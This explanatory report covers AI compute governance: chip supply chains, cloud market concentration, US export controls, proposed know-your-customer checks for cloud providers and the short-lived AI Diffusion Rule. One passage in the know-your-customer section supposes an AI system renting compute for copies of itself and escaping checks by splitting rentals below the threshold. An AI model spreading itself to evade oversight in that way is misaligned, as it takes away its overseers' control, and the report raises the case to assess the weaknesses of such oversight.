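# Cloud providers and AI chips as points of control: trusted-operator rules and chip provenance

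## Why advanced AI depends on a few data-centre operators

An AI chip is a processor built for the parallel arithmetic that artificial intelligence requires. Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, is the usual example and unit of measure. The companies that develop the most advanced AI systems run tens of thousands of these chips at once, and several of them do so mostly in other companies' data centres. A few firms own those data centres and a few others design and make the chips, so governments have few companies to regulate. The United States has restricted who may buy the most powerful chips since 2022, and who may rent them since November 2026. Other proposals would make cloud providers (companies that rent out computing in data centres they own or lease) check their customers, reserve chips for operators that a government has cleared, or trace each chip from its designer to the rack where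 it is installed.

### Chips, clusters and data centres

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's AI systems, consists mostly of a very large set of numbers called parameters, and running it means repeatedly multiplying and adding those numbers. AI chips suit this work far better than ordinary processors because they do thousands of simple multiplications at once, rather than a few complicated operations in sequence. Manufacturers typically mount eight chips in a server, and operators stack the servers in racks. A cluster is a group of racks on a network fast enough for all the chips to work on one task. The data centre is the building that houses the cluster, with its power supply, cooling and guards. People in the field call processing power "compute".

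Training sets a model's parameters. Developers split the training data among many chips, and each chip runs its share through the model and calculates how the parameters should change. The chips then combine their results and update the model. The next round usually has to wait for the results to be combined, so one slow connection can leave thousands of chips idle. A large model also does not fit on a single chip. A trillion parameters at two bytes each take up 2,000 gigabytes, and the standard H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so at least 25 chips have to hold one copy between them and exchange intermediate results. Developers therefore want their chips in one building, or in a few sites connected by dedicated fibre.

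Training a frontier model (one of the most capable of its time) within months takes thousands of chips. Outside estimates put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, at about 2 × 10²⁵ operations. An H100 chip can perform about 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and perhaps 40% of that in practice. At that rate, the training would take nearly 1,600 years on one chip, or about two months on ten thousand. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes data centres with tens of thousands of chips as typical for frontier models.

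Deployment, or inference, is the use of a finished model to answer requests. Each request occupies one server or a small group of servers, often for seconds. Requests from different users do not depend on one another, so a developer can spread them over many sites in many countries. Deployment is expensive because there are so many users; OpenAI has around a billion. *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), from the research organisation Epoch AI, splits OpenAI's 2025 compute roughly evenly between inference and research and development, which includes training. Deployment can be harder for a regulator to detect than a big training run, which needs a large block of linked chips, because it can blend into ordinary traffic.

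### From designer to tenant

Nvidia, in California, designs the H100 chip but does not manufacture it. TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry (a contract chip factory), etches the design onto silicon wafers. A packager joins the bare chip to its memory and mounts both on a base that attaches to a circuit board. TSMC does much of this work itself; independent packagers are called OSATs, for outsourced semiconductor assembly and test. A server maker such as Foxconn, Dell or Supermicro builds the packaged chip into a machine, which an operator buys and installs in a data centre. A tenant then rents time on the machine over a network, possibly from another continent.

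Nvidia's immediate customer can be a server maker, which then supplies the data-centre operator. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, a database of who holds the world's AI chips, chip vendors book a sale when they deliver to that immediate customer, and weeks or months can pass before the hardware runs in a working cluster. The chip designer's sales records are therefore not enough to establish where a chip ended up. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs export controls within the US Commerce Department, has also regulated earlier stages of the supply chain. Its *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) added due-diligence procedures for foundries and packagers.

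There are several kinds of data-centre operator. Hyperscalers are the largest cloud and data-centre companies: Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta and, in some counts, Oracle. Neoclouds are newer, smaller companies that mainly rent out AI chips. Lightwave's *Amazon, Microsoft and Google command 63% of the cloud infrastructure services market* (2025) calls this business GPU-as-a-service, after the graphics processing units from which Nvidia's AI chips descend. CoreWeave is the leading neocloud, and others include Crusoe, Nebius and Nscale. Owners of colocation sites rent out floor space, power and cooling to customers who bring their own machines, so they may know very little about what runs inside. A few AI laboratories own their data centres. Before SpaceX acquired Elon Musk's AI company xAI, Epoch AI counted xAI as the only major independent developer that owned most of the compute it used.

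These categories overlap. Microsoft rents capacity from neoclouds and resells it to its own customers. Meta has no cloud division and rents capacity from Google and CoreWeave in addition to what it owns. SpaceX now rents some of its capacity to Anthropic and Google. Outside investors own part of some data centres through joint ventures. Heim and colleagues therefore focus on the legal entity that owns and operates the data centre. They also include companies that supply compute only to themselves, so that a laboratory could not escape oversight by calling its use internal.

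### Why ownership concentrates

The first barrier is money. AI capital spending is approaching $1 trillion a year, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute*, and OpenAI alone has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Few companies can spend that much before the revenue arrives. Heim and colleagues attribute developers' frequent choice to rent compute to this upfront cost and to economies of scale.

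Electricity is a separate constraint, and even well-funded operators cannot always get it quickly. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, and Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice as much power as its chips, so 100,000 H100s need about 140 megawatts. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) put the demand of the world's AI chips at more than 10 gigawatts in January 2026, about twice the consumption of New York City. An operator that already has a site and a grid connection can be years ahead of one that is still applying for a connection.

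Networking also favours large clusters. Twenty clusters of 1,000 chips cannot easily replace one of 20,000, because a large training run needs fast links among all of its chips. Few engineers can keep a cluster of that size running when parts of it fail.

Nvidia has disclosed several times, most recently in January 2026, that its top four or five customers brought in about half of its data-centre revenue, as Epoch AI notes in its methodology. Being one of those customers is a major advantage when chips are scarce. Hyperscalers' own customers can also face unequal access. Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator's *Why and How to Regulate Cloud Computing* cites a US Federal Trade Commission finding that hyperscalers put large companies in which they had invested ahead of smaller start-ups when chips ran short.

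Long contracts reinforce this dependence on a few operators. A cloud company's backlog is the contracted revenue it has yet to earn. At the end of 2025, the backlog was $244 billion at AWS, Amazon's cloud business, and $240 billion at Google Cloud (TechRadar, *Cloud spending soars as hyperscalers up AI investment*, 2026). Nine months later, Google Cloud's had more than doubled to about $560.8 billion, with over 55% due as revenue within two years (Qian, *Amazon, Microsoft and Alphabet Cloud Comparison*, 2026). Orders of that size help an operator finance its next data centre. They also commit customers, who would have to pay to leave anyway because the large clouds charge for moving data out, though not for moving it in.

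### Who owns the chips and who sells the service

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute in the fourth quarter of 2025, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Epoch AI measures compute in H100-equivalents, dividing a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic by the H100's. Google's TPUv7, which Google designed itself, counts as about 2.3. The ownership shares are approximate because Epoch AI builds them from company disclosures and analysts' estimates, covers chips from only five manufacturers and leaves out smuggled ones.

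The other measure is revenue. Synergy Research Group, a market-analysis firm, put worldwide revenue from cloud infrastructure services at $167.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with AWS taking 26%, Microsoft 19% and Google 16%, according to TelecomTV's *AI drives cloud services sector growth to 55% in Q3* (2026). ChannelNews' *Le marché du cloud bondit de 55% au troisième trimestre* (2026) also lists Oracle and Alibaba at 4% each, SpaceX at 3%, and CoreWeave and Anthropic at 2% each. AI services make up only about a third of this market. Meta owns a great many chips but sells no cloud services. Anthropic owns very little hardware but makes the top ten because Synergy counts the platform services it sells on rented machines.

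The two measures have also moved in different directions, though over different periods. The five hyperscalers' share of chips rose through 2024 and 2025, while the top three clouds' share of revenue fell during 2026 as neoclouds and AI laboratories took business. Computer Weekly's *Cloud revenues up 35% YoY in a hot market that’s accelerating* (2026) reported a 63% revenue share for the first quarter, and by the third quarter it was 61%. A company can lose cloud market share and still accumulate chips for its own use, so falling market share is weak evidence that control of compute is spreading. It is unclear whether the concentration will last.

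Neither measure shows who uses the chips. Epoch AI separately estimates how much compute five leading developers used in December 2025 and identifies the companies that supply it.

| Developer | Compute used, in H100-equivalents (median) | 90% interval | Main owner of the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Microsoft, Oracle, CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google, its parent |
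| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | Amazon, Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta, its parent |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Itself |

The medians add up to about 6.1 million. The world total had passed 15 million by January 2026, when Epoch AI published its count. Much of the remainder is used for advertising, recommendations and product features at Google and Meta, or serves other cloud customers.

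OpenAI's computing capacity grew from about 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023 to 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025, nearly all of it on other companies' hardware. At that point, a regulator who wanted to see most of what OpenAI and Anthropic were running could have gone to five data-centre operators. Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceXAI are harder to oversee this way because each belongs to the same company as its data-centre operator, so a rule requiring operators to check their customers would have these companies check themselves.

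### Export controls and the measure of a chip

The United States has the most direct legal control over this chain. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists goods that require a licence to be sent to certain destinations or users. It imposed controls on advanced computing chips in October 2022 and amended them a year later in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Officials review some licence applications case by case and refuse others unless the applicant can overcome a presumption of denial. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved certain chips for China and Macau from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

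The strictest rules apply to Country Group D:5, the countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the group includes China and that, for this purpose, China includes Hong Kong. The rules on AI chips cover Macau as well as the group. They also apply to buyers located elsewhere if their ultimate parent, the company at the top of the chain of ownership, is headquartered in a restricted country. A Singapore firm that belongs to a group headquartered in Shenzhen therefore counts as a restricted-country company.

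US rules already limited chip exports to such companies before BIS introduced its remote-access rule on 19 November 2026. Remote access means using a chip over a network without possessing it. The law on renting chips in third countries was less settled before the rule, according to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

On 29 September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "Super Intelligence". The order covers the same technologies as before and does not require agencies to revise older regulations, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. The "Super Intelligence (SI) semiconductors" in the Bureau of Industry and Security's new rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), are therefore AI chips. The term does not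 refer to machines that surpass human ability, which is its meaning in writing on AI safety.

To decide which chips are powerful enough to control, and how many of them amount to a significant quantity, BIS uses total processing performance, or TPP:

TPP = peak operations per second, in trillions × bit length of the operation

Bit length is the number of binary digits in each number the chip processes. Shorter numbers are less precise but faster to process, so multiplying operations per second by bit length makes speeds at different precisions comparable. An H100 performs about 2,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, so its TPP is about 2,000 × 8, or 16,000. At 16 bits it performs half as many operations a second, which gives the same TPP.

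National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) reports that the remote-access rule sets a threshold of 12 million TPP. At 16,000 TPP per H100, that is 750 H100s, which matches the TechCrunch figure cited in The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). On the earlier assumptions, 750 H100s would take about two years to complete a training run the size of GPT-4's.

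### What the parties dispute

Governments, companies and researchers disagree about how to use this leverage. Some would require cloud providers to run know-your-customer (KYC) checks, which establish who a customer is, who owns it and what it intends to do. Others would sell chips only to approved operators, or at least give those operators easier terms. Supporters of the remote-access rule want the limits on renting chips to match the limits on buying them. Advocates of chip provenance want a verifiable record of who designed, made, packaged, sold and holds each chip. Investigators could use it to detect diversion, the movement of a chip to a place or user for which its export was not authorised. Opponents of heavy conditions would sell more freely because they fear driving foreign buyers to other suppliers. Critics of the whole approach object to any scheme that makes AI more dependent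 on a few large providers.

Much of the disagreement is about four questions of fact. How much of the world's AI computing can such rules cover? Can a supplier identify its real customer behind resellers and shell companies? Can anyone verify remotely that an installed chip is where its owner says it is? Does keeping AI systems in a few large data centres make them safer, or does it expose more of them to a single failure or attack?

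## The case for making cloud providers check their customers

Governments mostly learn about advanced AI from the companies that build it. A rule can require developers to report large training runs, but an official who receives no report cannot tell whether a developer had no such run or failed to report it. Heim and colleagues propose using cloud providers as a second source of information. A provider knows how many of its machines a developer used and for how long because it bills for them.

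States already use private firms in this way. Banks must identify their customers and report suspicious payments, and airlines must keep passenger records and refuse boarding in certain cases. Cloud providers that can support frontier AI are far fewer than banks, and each typically serves several AI companies. Providers can also sort customers by how much computing power they rent. Someone who rents eight chips for a week is not training a frontier model, and the proposal would exempt such customers.

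Compute also suits regulation better than the other ingredients of an AI model, such as data and algorithms. Officials can detect a frontier-scale cluster because it fills a large building and draws as much power as a town. They can measure its capacity because chips can be counted and their speeds are known. The owner can also deny a particular customer access to the cluster, whereas nobody can take back a published algorithm.

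Compute is easier to withhold when it is rented than when it is sold. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) points out that an exporter cannot recall a chip or control its use once it has left the country, and that a buyer can combine it with other chips. A cloud provider can cut off a renter's access at any time. For this reason, Egan and Heim opposed a blanket ban on renting to Chinese customers and preferred to monitor large users and restrict the dangerous ones.

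### Four roles for a provider

Heim and colleagues would give providers four roles: securer, record keeper, verifier and enforcer.

A provider acts as a securer when it protects the models on its machines from theft. The parameters of a trillion-parameter model fit on a single disk, and a thief who copies them gets the result of a very expensive training run. The law could require any data centre that hosts frontier training to meet a security standard, as US rules already do for data centres that hold health or defence data. Providers are responsible for the locks, guards, firmware and firewalls, and customers for their own staff and accounts. Heim and colleagues judged in 2024 that good practice by both would stop most opportunistic attackers but almost certainly not state-backed hackers, so a useful standard would have to go well beyond existing practice.

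Record keeping is the easiest role because providers already do most of it for billing. They would have to record who rented which chips and when, and keep those records for a fixed period. If an AI system later caused serious harm, investigators could use the records to find out who had trained it. Providers could hold the detailed records themselves and give them to the government only after a lawful demand.

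Verification means comparing those records with what the customer has claimed. A developer might declare that it is training several models, each too small to require reporting. The provider would check whether the pattern of use fits that claim and ask for an explanation if it does not. Spot checks might be enough for low-risk customers, with continuous monitoring for the riskiest.

As an enforcer, a provider would refuse access to a large cluster until the customer proved it had notified the government. It could also slow a suspicious job or cut off a customer that broke the rules. Providers routinely close accounts, but blocking a particular model is much harder because the provider generally cannot tell which model is running without looking at the customer's code or data.

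These roles work less well when the provider and customer are the same firm, or close partners with a shared interest in false reports. The section on the case against relying on a few large providers discusses this problem further.

### The know-your-customer scheme

Egan and Heim had already worked out the customer checks in detail, modeling them on banking. Their scheme starts with a threshold, set in total operations. A provider bills by the chip-hour and knows how fast each chip is, so it can calculate the total without accessing the customer's data. They suggested starting at roughly the compute used for GPT-4 or Claude 2, which in 2023 would have covered only a handful of models. Government and industry would revise the figure regularly, lowering it if better algorithms reduced the compute needed to train dangerous models, or raising it if society became better able to cope with them.

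The compute threshold set in 2023 soon needed revising. At 40% utilisation, OpenAI's entire computing capacity at the end of 2025 would have needed roughly eight hours to perform as many operations as GPT-4's training did. Left unchanged, the threshold would now cover much work well behind the frontier.

A customer expected to cross the threshold would have to give the provider its proof of incorporation, registered address and tax number, and the names of its directors and senior managers. The provider would also identify the beneficial owners, the people who ultimately control the company or own at least 25% of it, and check the information against government registers. The customer would describe in general terms what the chips were for and, where relevant, who was subletting them. Most companies have already given their banks much of this information. A section below covers the harder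 question of whether such checks can expose a determined buyer behind a shell company.

The provider would then look for red flags. An obvious one is a name on the Entity List, the US register of foreign parties to which exports need a licence. Others include directors with current posts at research institutions in a country of concern, large data flows to or from such a country, and money of unclear origin. A request for far more compute than today's leading models need would be another, since it could be the first sign of a sudden advance. The provider would keep monitoring after approval, in case a customer had ordered chips to deploy a model but seemed to be training one.

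Providers would report customers who fit a government-defined high-risk profile to a new unit in the Commerce Department. The unit could order a provider to pause or end service, and BIS could require a licence before any provider sold compute above the threshold to a company on the Entity List. Fines would give providers a reason to comply. Egan and Heim drew this lesson from the Bank Secrecy Act, the US law that made banks report large cash transactions. Regulators barely enforced the law between 1972 and 1985, and many banks ignored it. A $500,000 penalty against the Bank of Boston then led to a sharp rise in reports.

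Banks' customer checks are also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that financial-crime compliance cost institutions $274.1 billion worldwide in 2022. They expected the burden on cloud providers to be low, though, because very few customers would cross the threshold and orders worth tens of millions of dollars usually go through a sales team anyway.

They also mention that the checks would require an AI system trying to rent computers for copies of itself to prove that it was a legitimate legal entity. However, the system could avoid the full check by renting less than the threshold, so the scheme would do little to stop one that spread across many small rentals.

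### An order that crosses the threshold

Suppose a start-up rents 8,000 H100s for 50 days and the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵ operations, roughly GPT-4's total. At 10¹⁵ operations a second and 40% utilisation, each chip performs:

10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 86,400 seconds ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁹ operations a day

The 8,000 chips together perform about 2.8 × 10²³ operations a day, or 1.4 × 10²⁵ over the contract. That is 69% of the threshold, so the provider can begin with its ordinary commercial checks. Egan and Heim suggest warnings at levels such as 50% and 80%, and the 50% warning would come on day 37.

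Near the end of the contract, the start-up asks for another 40 days. The new total would be about 2.5 × 10²⁵, so the provider begins the full check immediately. The start-up cannot explain who controls the investment fund that owns 30% of its shares, so the provider asks for documents and, if the case fits the government's high-risk profile, reports it. The 80% warning comes on day 58, and the running total reaches the threshold on day 73. If the check is still incomplete by then, the provider ends access.

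The dates depend heavily on how the rule counts operations. If the provider assumed that every chip ran at its peak speed, the start-up would cross the threshold on day 29. Heim and colleagues distinguish between a theoretical estimate, which a provider can make from its bills, and an empirical one based on measurements such as the activity counters built into the chips. A regulator would have to choose between them and, if it chose the theoretical estimate, set the utilisation to assume. Either way, the total is an upper limit on the compute used to train any one model, because developers also run many experiments. Egan and Heim estimate that developing a model can use two to four times as much compute as the training itself.

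The start-up could also split the order between two providers, training for 45 days with the first, then copying the half-finished model to the second and training for another 45 days there. Each provider would count about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, and neither count would reach the threshold. Bank customers did much the same when they broke up large cash transactions to stay under the $10,000 reporting limit, a practice known as structuring.

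Heim and colleagues offer several answers. Providers could watch the rate of use as well as the total, since 8,000 linked chips can reach the threshold in 73 days regardless of the contract terms. They could also share information about large customers. Competition law may restrict such exchanges between rivals, but private set intersection would let two providers identify their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists. This method would miss a customer that used a different company name with each provider, so it depends on good ownership checks.

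They also argue that splitting becomes impractical at the frontier. Each new generation of models has usually needed about ten times as much compute as the last, so if the threshold were just above current models, a developer building the next generation would need more than ten providers to stay below it at each one. This argument holds for a developer that wants to go far past the threshold, but the start-up wants to exceed it by only a quarter, so two providers are enough.

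### What a provider can observe

Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and studied the privacy policies of others. They found that providers already had much of the information the scheme would need.

| Information | What it can reveal | Can a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, and the network linking them | Whether a large training run is possible | Hardly or not at all |
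| Hours of use | The upper limit on compute used | Hardly or not at all |
| Power draw | How hard the chips are working | Yes, at a substantial cost in efficiency |
| Traffic between servers | Which machines are working on the same task | Yes, possibly at a substantial cost |
| Traffic to the outside world | Whether machines elsewhere are taking part | Yes, by altering the traffic |
| Code, training data and model design | What the customer is building | Providers do not normally inspect these |

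A frontier training run in 2024 had a recognisable pattern. Tens of thousands of chips worked at a fairly constant rate and exchanged data with each other in regular ways, with little traffic to the internet. A deployed model, by contrast, exchanges data steadily with outside users, and its load tends to rise and fall with demand.

Evidence that software can reliably tell kinds of computing work apart is promising but limited. A classifier trained on records of more than 3,000 jobs run on AI chips at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology recognised ten model designs with 95% accuracy. Heim and colleagues warn that classification is harder in real data centres. In most such studies the researchers ran the jobs themselves, so the software and data were more uniform than a commercial provider's would be, and the tests covered few types and sizes of cluster. Recognising a model's design is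 also a different task from telling training apart from deployment.

Even 95% accuracy may be too low. Suppose a provider screens 1,000 large jobs, ten of which are frontier training runs, and misjudges 5% of each group. It would correctly flag nine or ten training runs and wrongly flag about 50 other jobs. Reporting all of them to the government would be unfair to the innocent customers and waste investigators' time.

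Training methods have also changed, and developers now make heavy use of reinforcement learning, in which a model produces many answers and the developer adjusts its parameters according to how good they are. Producing the answers is the same computation as deployment, so training is now harder to distinguish from deployment. Heim and colleagues had expected the patterns to shift and wanted providers to keep updating their methods. They also proposed that customers declare what they are doing, software compare the declaration with the pattern of use, and staff follow up doubtful cases. For now, chip counts and hours are much firmer evidence than any automatic label of the workload.

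A provider cannot learn from these measurements what data a model was trained on, how the customer tested it for safety, or whether the finished model is dangerous. Heim and colleagues reject reading the customer's files as unacceptable, though it might answer some of those questions. They see more hope in confidential computing, which uses a sealed area of the chip that even the machine's owner cannot inspect. The chip can produce a trustworthy statement about the work, such as that the customer ran a particular safety test, without revealing the model. The H100 has this feature, but in 2024 nobody had yet fully proved such checks in commercial use.

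Checking customers could expose trade secrets even if providers don't open their files, because the size and timing of a training run are valuable to a competitor. Providers already have that information, so the new risk comes from passing it to others. Reporting only suspected violations would reduce that risk, though foreign customers may still worry about a US company holding their records. Heim and colleagues acknowledge this problem and note that in 2022 the US government used its foreign-intelligence powers to obtain access to at least 42,000 Microsoft accounts.

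The privacy objection is weaker against a rule that covers only frontier training, because those customers are large companies and laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation mainly protect individuals. It is much stronger against a rule that covers every customer, as the US proposal showed.

### The American attempt

In January 2021, President Trump signed the first US order on checking cloud customers, Executive Order 13984. It was meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers under false names and had little to do with AI. The order required the Department of Commerce to propose rules under which US providers would verify the identity of foreign account holders (Department of Commerce, 2024). The rules would apply to infrastructure as a service (IaaS), in which customers rent basic computing and use it as they like. In its 2023 cybersecurity strategy, the Biden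 administration promised to implement the order.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 added reporting requirements for AI. Providers would have to report foreign customers who trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, about five times the estimated total for GPT-4. The 8,000 chips in the earlier example would need about a year to do that much work. Companies would also have to report the location of any cluster capable of more than 10²⁰ operations a second, equivalent to about 100,000 H100s.

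The Commerce Department published its proposed rule on 29 January 2024 and took comments until 29 April. US providers would have to run customer identification programmes and make sure their foreign resellers did too, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Proposed Requirements to Mitigate Risks Posed by Malicious Use*. Providers would also have to report known cases of foreign persons training large models that could be used for malicious cyber activity, such as social-engineering or denial-of-service attacks, according to Security Magazine.

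The proposal was both broader and narrower than the researchers wanted. Its identity checks covered all foreign customers, including those who rented a single ordinary server. Heim and colleagues report that critics thought such checks would do little against cyber threats, intrude on privacy and make US providers less competitive. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Deterring the Abuse of U.S. IaaS Products* describes an exemption in the proposal for providers with good programmes for deterring abuse. Belonging to a consortium for privacy-preserving data sharing would count in a provider's favour.

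The proposal also left out American customers. Under the 2023 order, domestic developers reported their own large training runs, and nobody had a duty to check those reports against a provider's records. The government could make a provider cut off foreign customers with a record of malicious cyber activity, but it had no explicit power to stop a foreign customer from training a model that might later prove dangerous. Both orders drew on emergency powers over dealings with foreigners, so Heim and colleagues thought comprehensive domestic oversight would probably need new legislation.

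Industry objected to the reporting duty too. The i2Coalition, a trade body for internet infrastructure companies, argued in *Comments of Internet Infrastructure Coalition* (2024) that providers should be able to rely on customers' own certifications about their AI models. This would cost providers little and spare them from prying into customers' work, but it would also restore the reliance on developers' word that the scheme was meant to end. A certification is more useful if the provider has to check it against the number of chips and hours billed.

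President Trump revoked the 2023 order on 20 January 2025, which ended the specific mandate to report AI training. He does not appear to have revoked his own 2021 order, so the basis for identity checks probably survives. AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted in its entry *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*. That entry relies on text from March 2025, and no final rule appears to have followed by early December 2026.

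The remote-access rule of November 2026 is the closest thing in force in the US to a duty to check cloud customers. Chip suppliers must ask whether a foreign data centre's customers have ties to restricted countries, and Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) notes that under the regulations data centres are expected to make such checks themselves. These checks concern a customer's nationality and ownership, whereas Egan and Heim wanted to know about every customer capable of training a frontier model, including American ones.

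It is unclear whether any other country requires cloud providers to check their customers. The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for large models on the companies that develop them. If only one country imposed the checks, customers could move their work abroad and that country's providers would lose business. Heim and colleagues therefore want common international standards, modeled on those against money laundering. They suggest that the United States and its allies could sell advanced chips only to countries that adopt the standards. They concede that this could hurt the US chip industry and would work only while the US and its allies kept their lead in chips.

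## The case for selling chips only to approved operators

Customer checks start once a provider has chips to rent out. A government that controls chip exports can act earlier by choosing which data-centre operators get the chips. Supporters of this approach want American AI chips to spread widely among partner countries, mostly through operators that accept conditions on security, ownership and reporting. Other buyers would need a licence or have to share a limited supply.

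The Biden administration made this case in its last days in *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which called for the world's AI to run "on American rails" and warned against moving the technology itself offshore. Supporters think that banning sales to partner countries and selling to anyone would both fail. A ban would deprive those countries' hospitals and universities of useful technology, and their governments would look for another supplier. Unrestricted sales would let front companies buy chips and pass them on to China.

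Approval also gives the exporter some influence after delivery. The exporter cannot recall a chip, but an operator that expects to buy 100,000 more over the next few years has a strong reason not to risk those purchases by selling 1,000 to a smuggler. A shell company set up to place one order has no future purchases to lose. Approval can also save work, because one thorough examination of an operator replaces a licence application for each shipment.

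The conditions protect AI models as well as chips. American developers run their models on machines abroad, and an operator that guards its buildings and networks well makes the parameters harder to steal. Finally, foreign governments have a reason to tighten their own export controls if their companies can then buy more chips.

### Validated end users

BIS already ran a validated end-user programme, which let pre-approved companies in China and India receive certain controlled goods without a licence for each shipment. In October 2024 it extended the programme to data centres (Federal Register, 2024). Operators in countries where AI chips needed a licence could apply, unless the country was under a US arms embargo.

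To apply, an operator had to list its current and potential customers and disclose any dealings with organisations on US sanctions and export-control lists. It had to describe the guards and access controls at each site, say which employees could reach the machines, and explain how it would detect and report security incidents. Officials asked how much computing each intended use required, which would help them spot an order too large for its stated purpose. The operator also had to keep prohibited vendors out of its supply chain.

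The Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State examined applications together. They also considered whether the operator's national government had given assurances about the safe and secure use of the chips. A government unwilling to negotiate with Washington could therefore hold back a well-run company.

Successful applicants received a letter with conditions suited to the risk. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could require them to admit US inspectors, deny access to people working for organisations of concern, and limit the computing power they sold to such organisations. They had to report to BIS every six months and could move chips within a country only to another of their own authorised sites. According to BIS, an interagency End-User Review Committee decided which companies to add to the list of approved operators and which to remove.

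This programme came closest to what supporters of approved-operator rules want, because officials examined each operator rather than just its country. Much of the evidence was the operator's own plans, though, so inspections were the main way to find out whether it followed them. Operators also had to show their customer lists to a foreign government, which some customers would dislike.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

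Three months later the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a much larger scheme, the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It required a licence to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, with exceptions based on the buyer's country, the size of the order and the operator's security.

Countries fell into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies and partners were in the top tier and could buy without limits. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists the 18 as Australia, Belgium, Britain, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden and Taiwan. Macau and the arms-embargoed countries, including China, were in the bottom tier. Every other country was in the middle tier, including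 EU members such as Poland and Austria.

Limits for the middle tier depended on the buyer. Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* gives the country caps in total processing performance (TPP), while the White House gave most of the limits as numbers of advanced chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), so the two sets of figures match closely when converted.

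| Buyer in a middle-tier country | Limit in TPP | Limit in H100s |
|---|---|---|
| One small buyer, without a licence | 26.9 million a year | About 1,700 |
| All larger unapproved buyers in the country together | 790 million | About 50,000 |
| The same buyers, if their government signed an agreement with the US | 1.58 billion | About 100,000 |
| One national validated end user | About 5.1 billion over two years | 320,000 |
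| One universal validated end user | No fixed figure | 7% of its own chips in any one country |

The 5.1 billion figure is 320,000 multiplied by the H100's TPP. Small orders did not count towards the country caps. To double its cap, a government had to align its export controls, clean-energy policy and technology security with those of the United States.

A universal validated end user had to be headquartered in the United States or a close ally. It could then build data centres in any country not under an arms embargo without seeking approval for each one. It had to keep at least 75% of its controlled chips in the top-tier countries and could put no more than 7% in any other country. An operator with a million H100s, for example, could have placed 250,000 outside the top tier, but no more than 70,000 in any one country, so it would have needed at least four countries to use the full allowance.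 The White House wanted these companies to expand abroad while keeping frontier training at home.

National validated end users could come from any country not under an arms embargo, but they needed approval for specified locations. An operator's nationality determined where and how much it could build, but the security requirements were the same for national and universal validated end users. An approved Polish company could have bought more than six times as many chips as all of Poland's larger unapproved buyers together, so it had a strong reason to apply.

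According to Mondaq, BIS also tried to address the security gaps that could arise if only one of the companies involved in a data centre made a security promise. One company may own the data centre while others guard it, own the chips, secure the network or use the computing power. Both kinds of validated end user had to report to BIS and accept restrictions on what they did with the chips. The rule separately restricted transfers of the parameters of the most advanced closed models and set security standards for storing them abroad. It left developers free to publish their models' parameters.

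The country caps allowed enough chips for most uses but far too few for frontier AI development. On the assumptions used earlier, 50,000 H100s in one cluster could repeat GPT-4's training in about 12 days. But they would provide only 3% of the computing power that OpenAI used in December 2025. Even the 320,000 chips allowed to a national validated end user would provide only about 18% of that computing power.

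### Why BIS never enforced the rule

Exporters had until 15 May 2025, 120 days, to comply with most of the rule, and a year to comply with three paragraphs of the validated end-user requirements, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) (2025). Two days before the May deadline, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, and BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore it, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025). BIS argued that the rule would burden American companies and damage relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

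The diplomatic complaint had some force. Poland is a NATO ally, and its government could reasonably ask why its companies faced a cap when Spanish ones did not. Supporters could reply that a secure Polish operator could avoid the cap by winning approval. The rule was dropped before anyone could learn whether approvals would come quickly enough to satisfy such countries.

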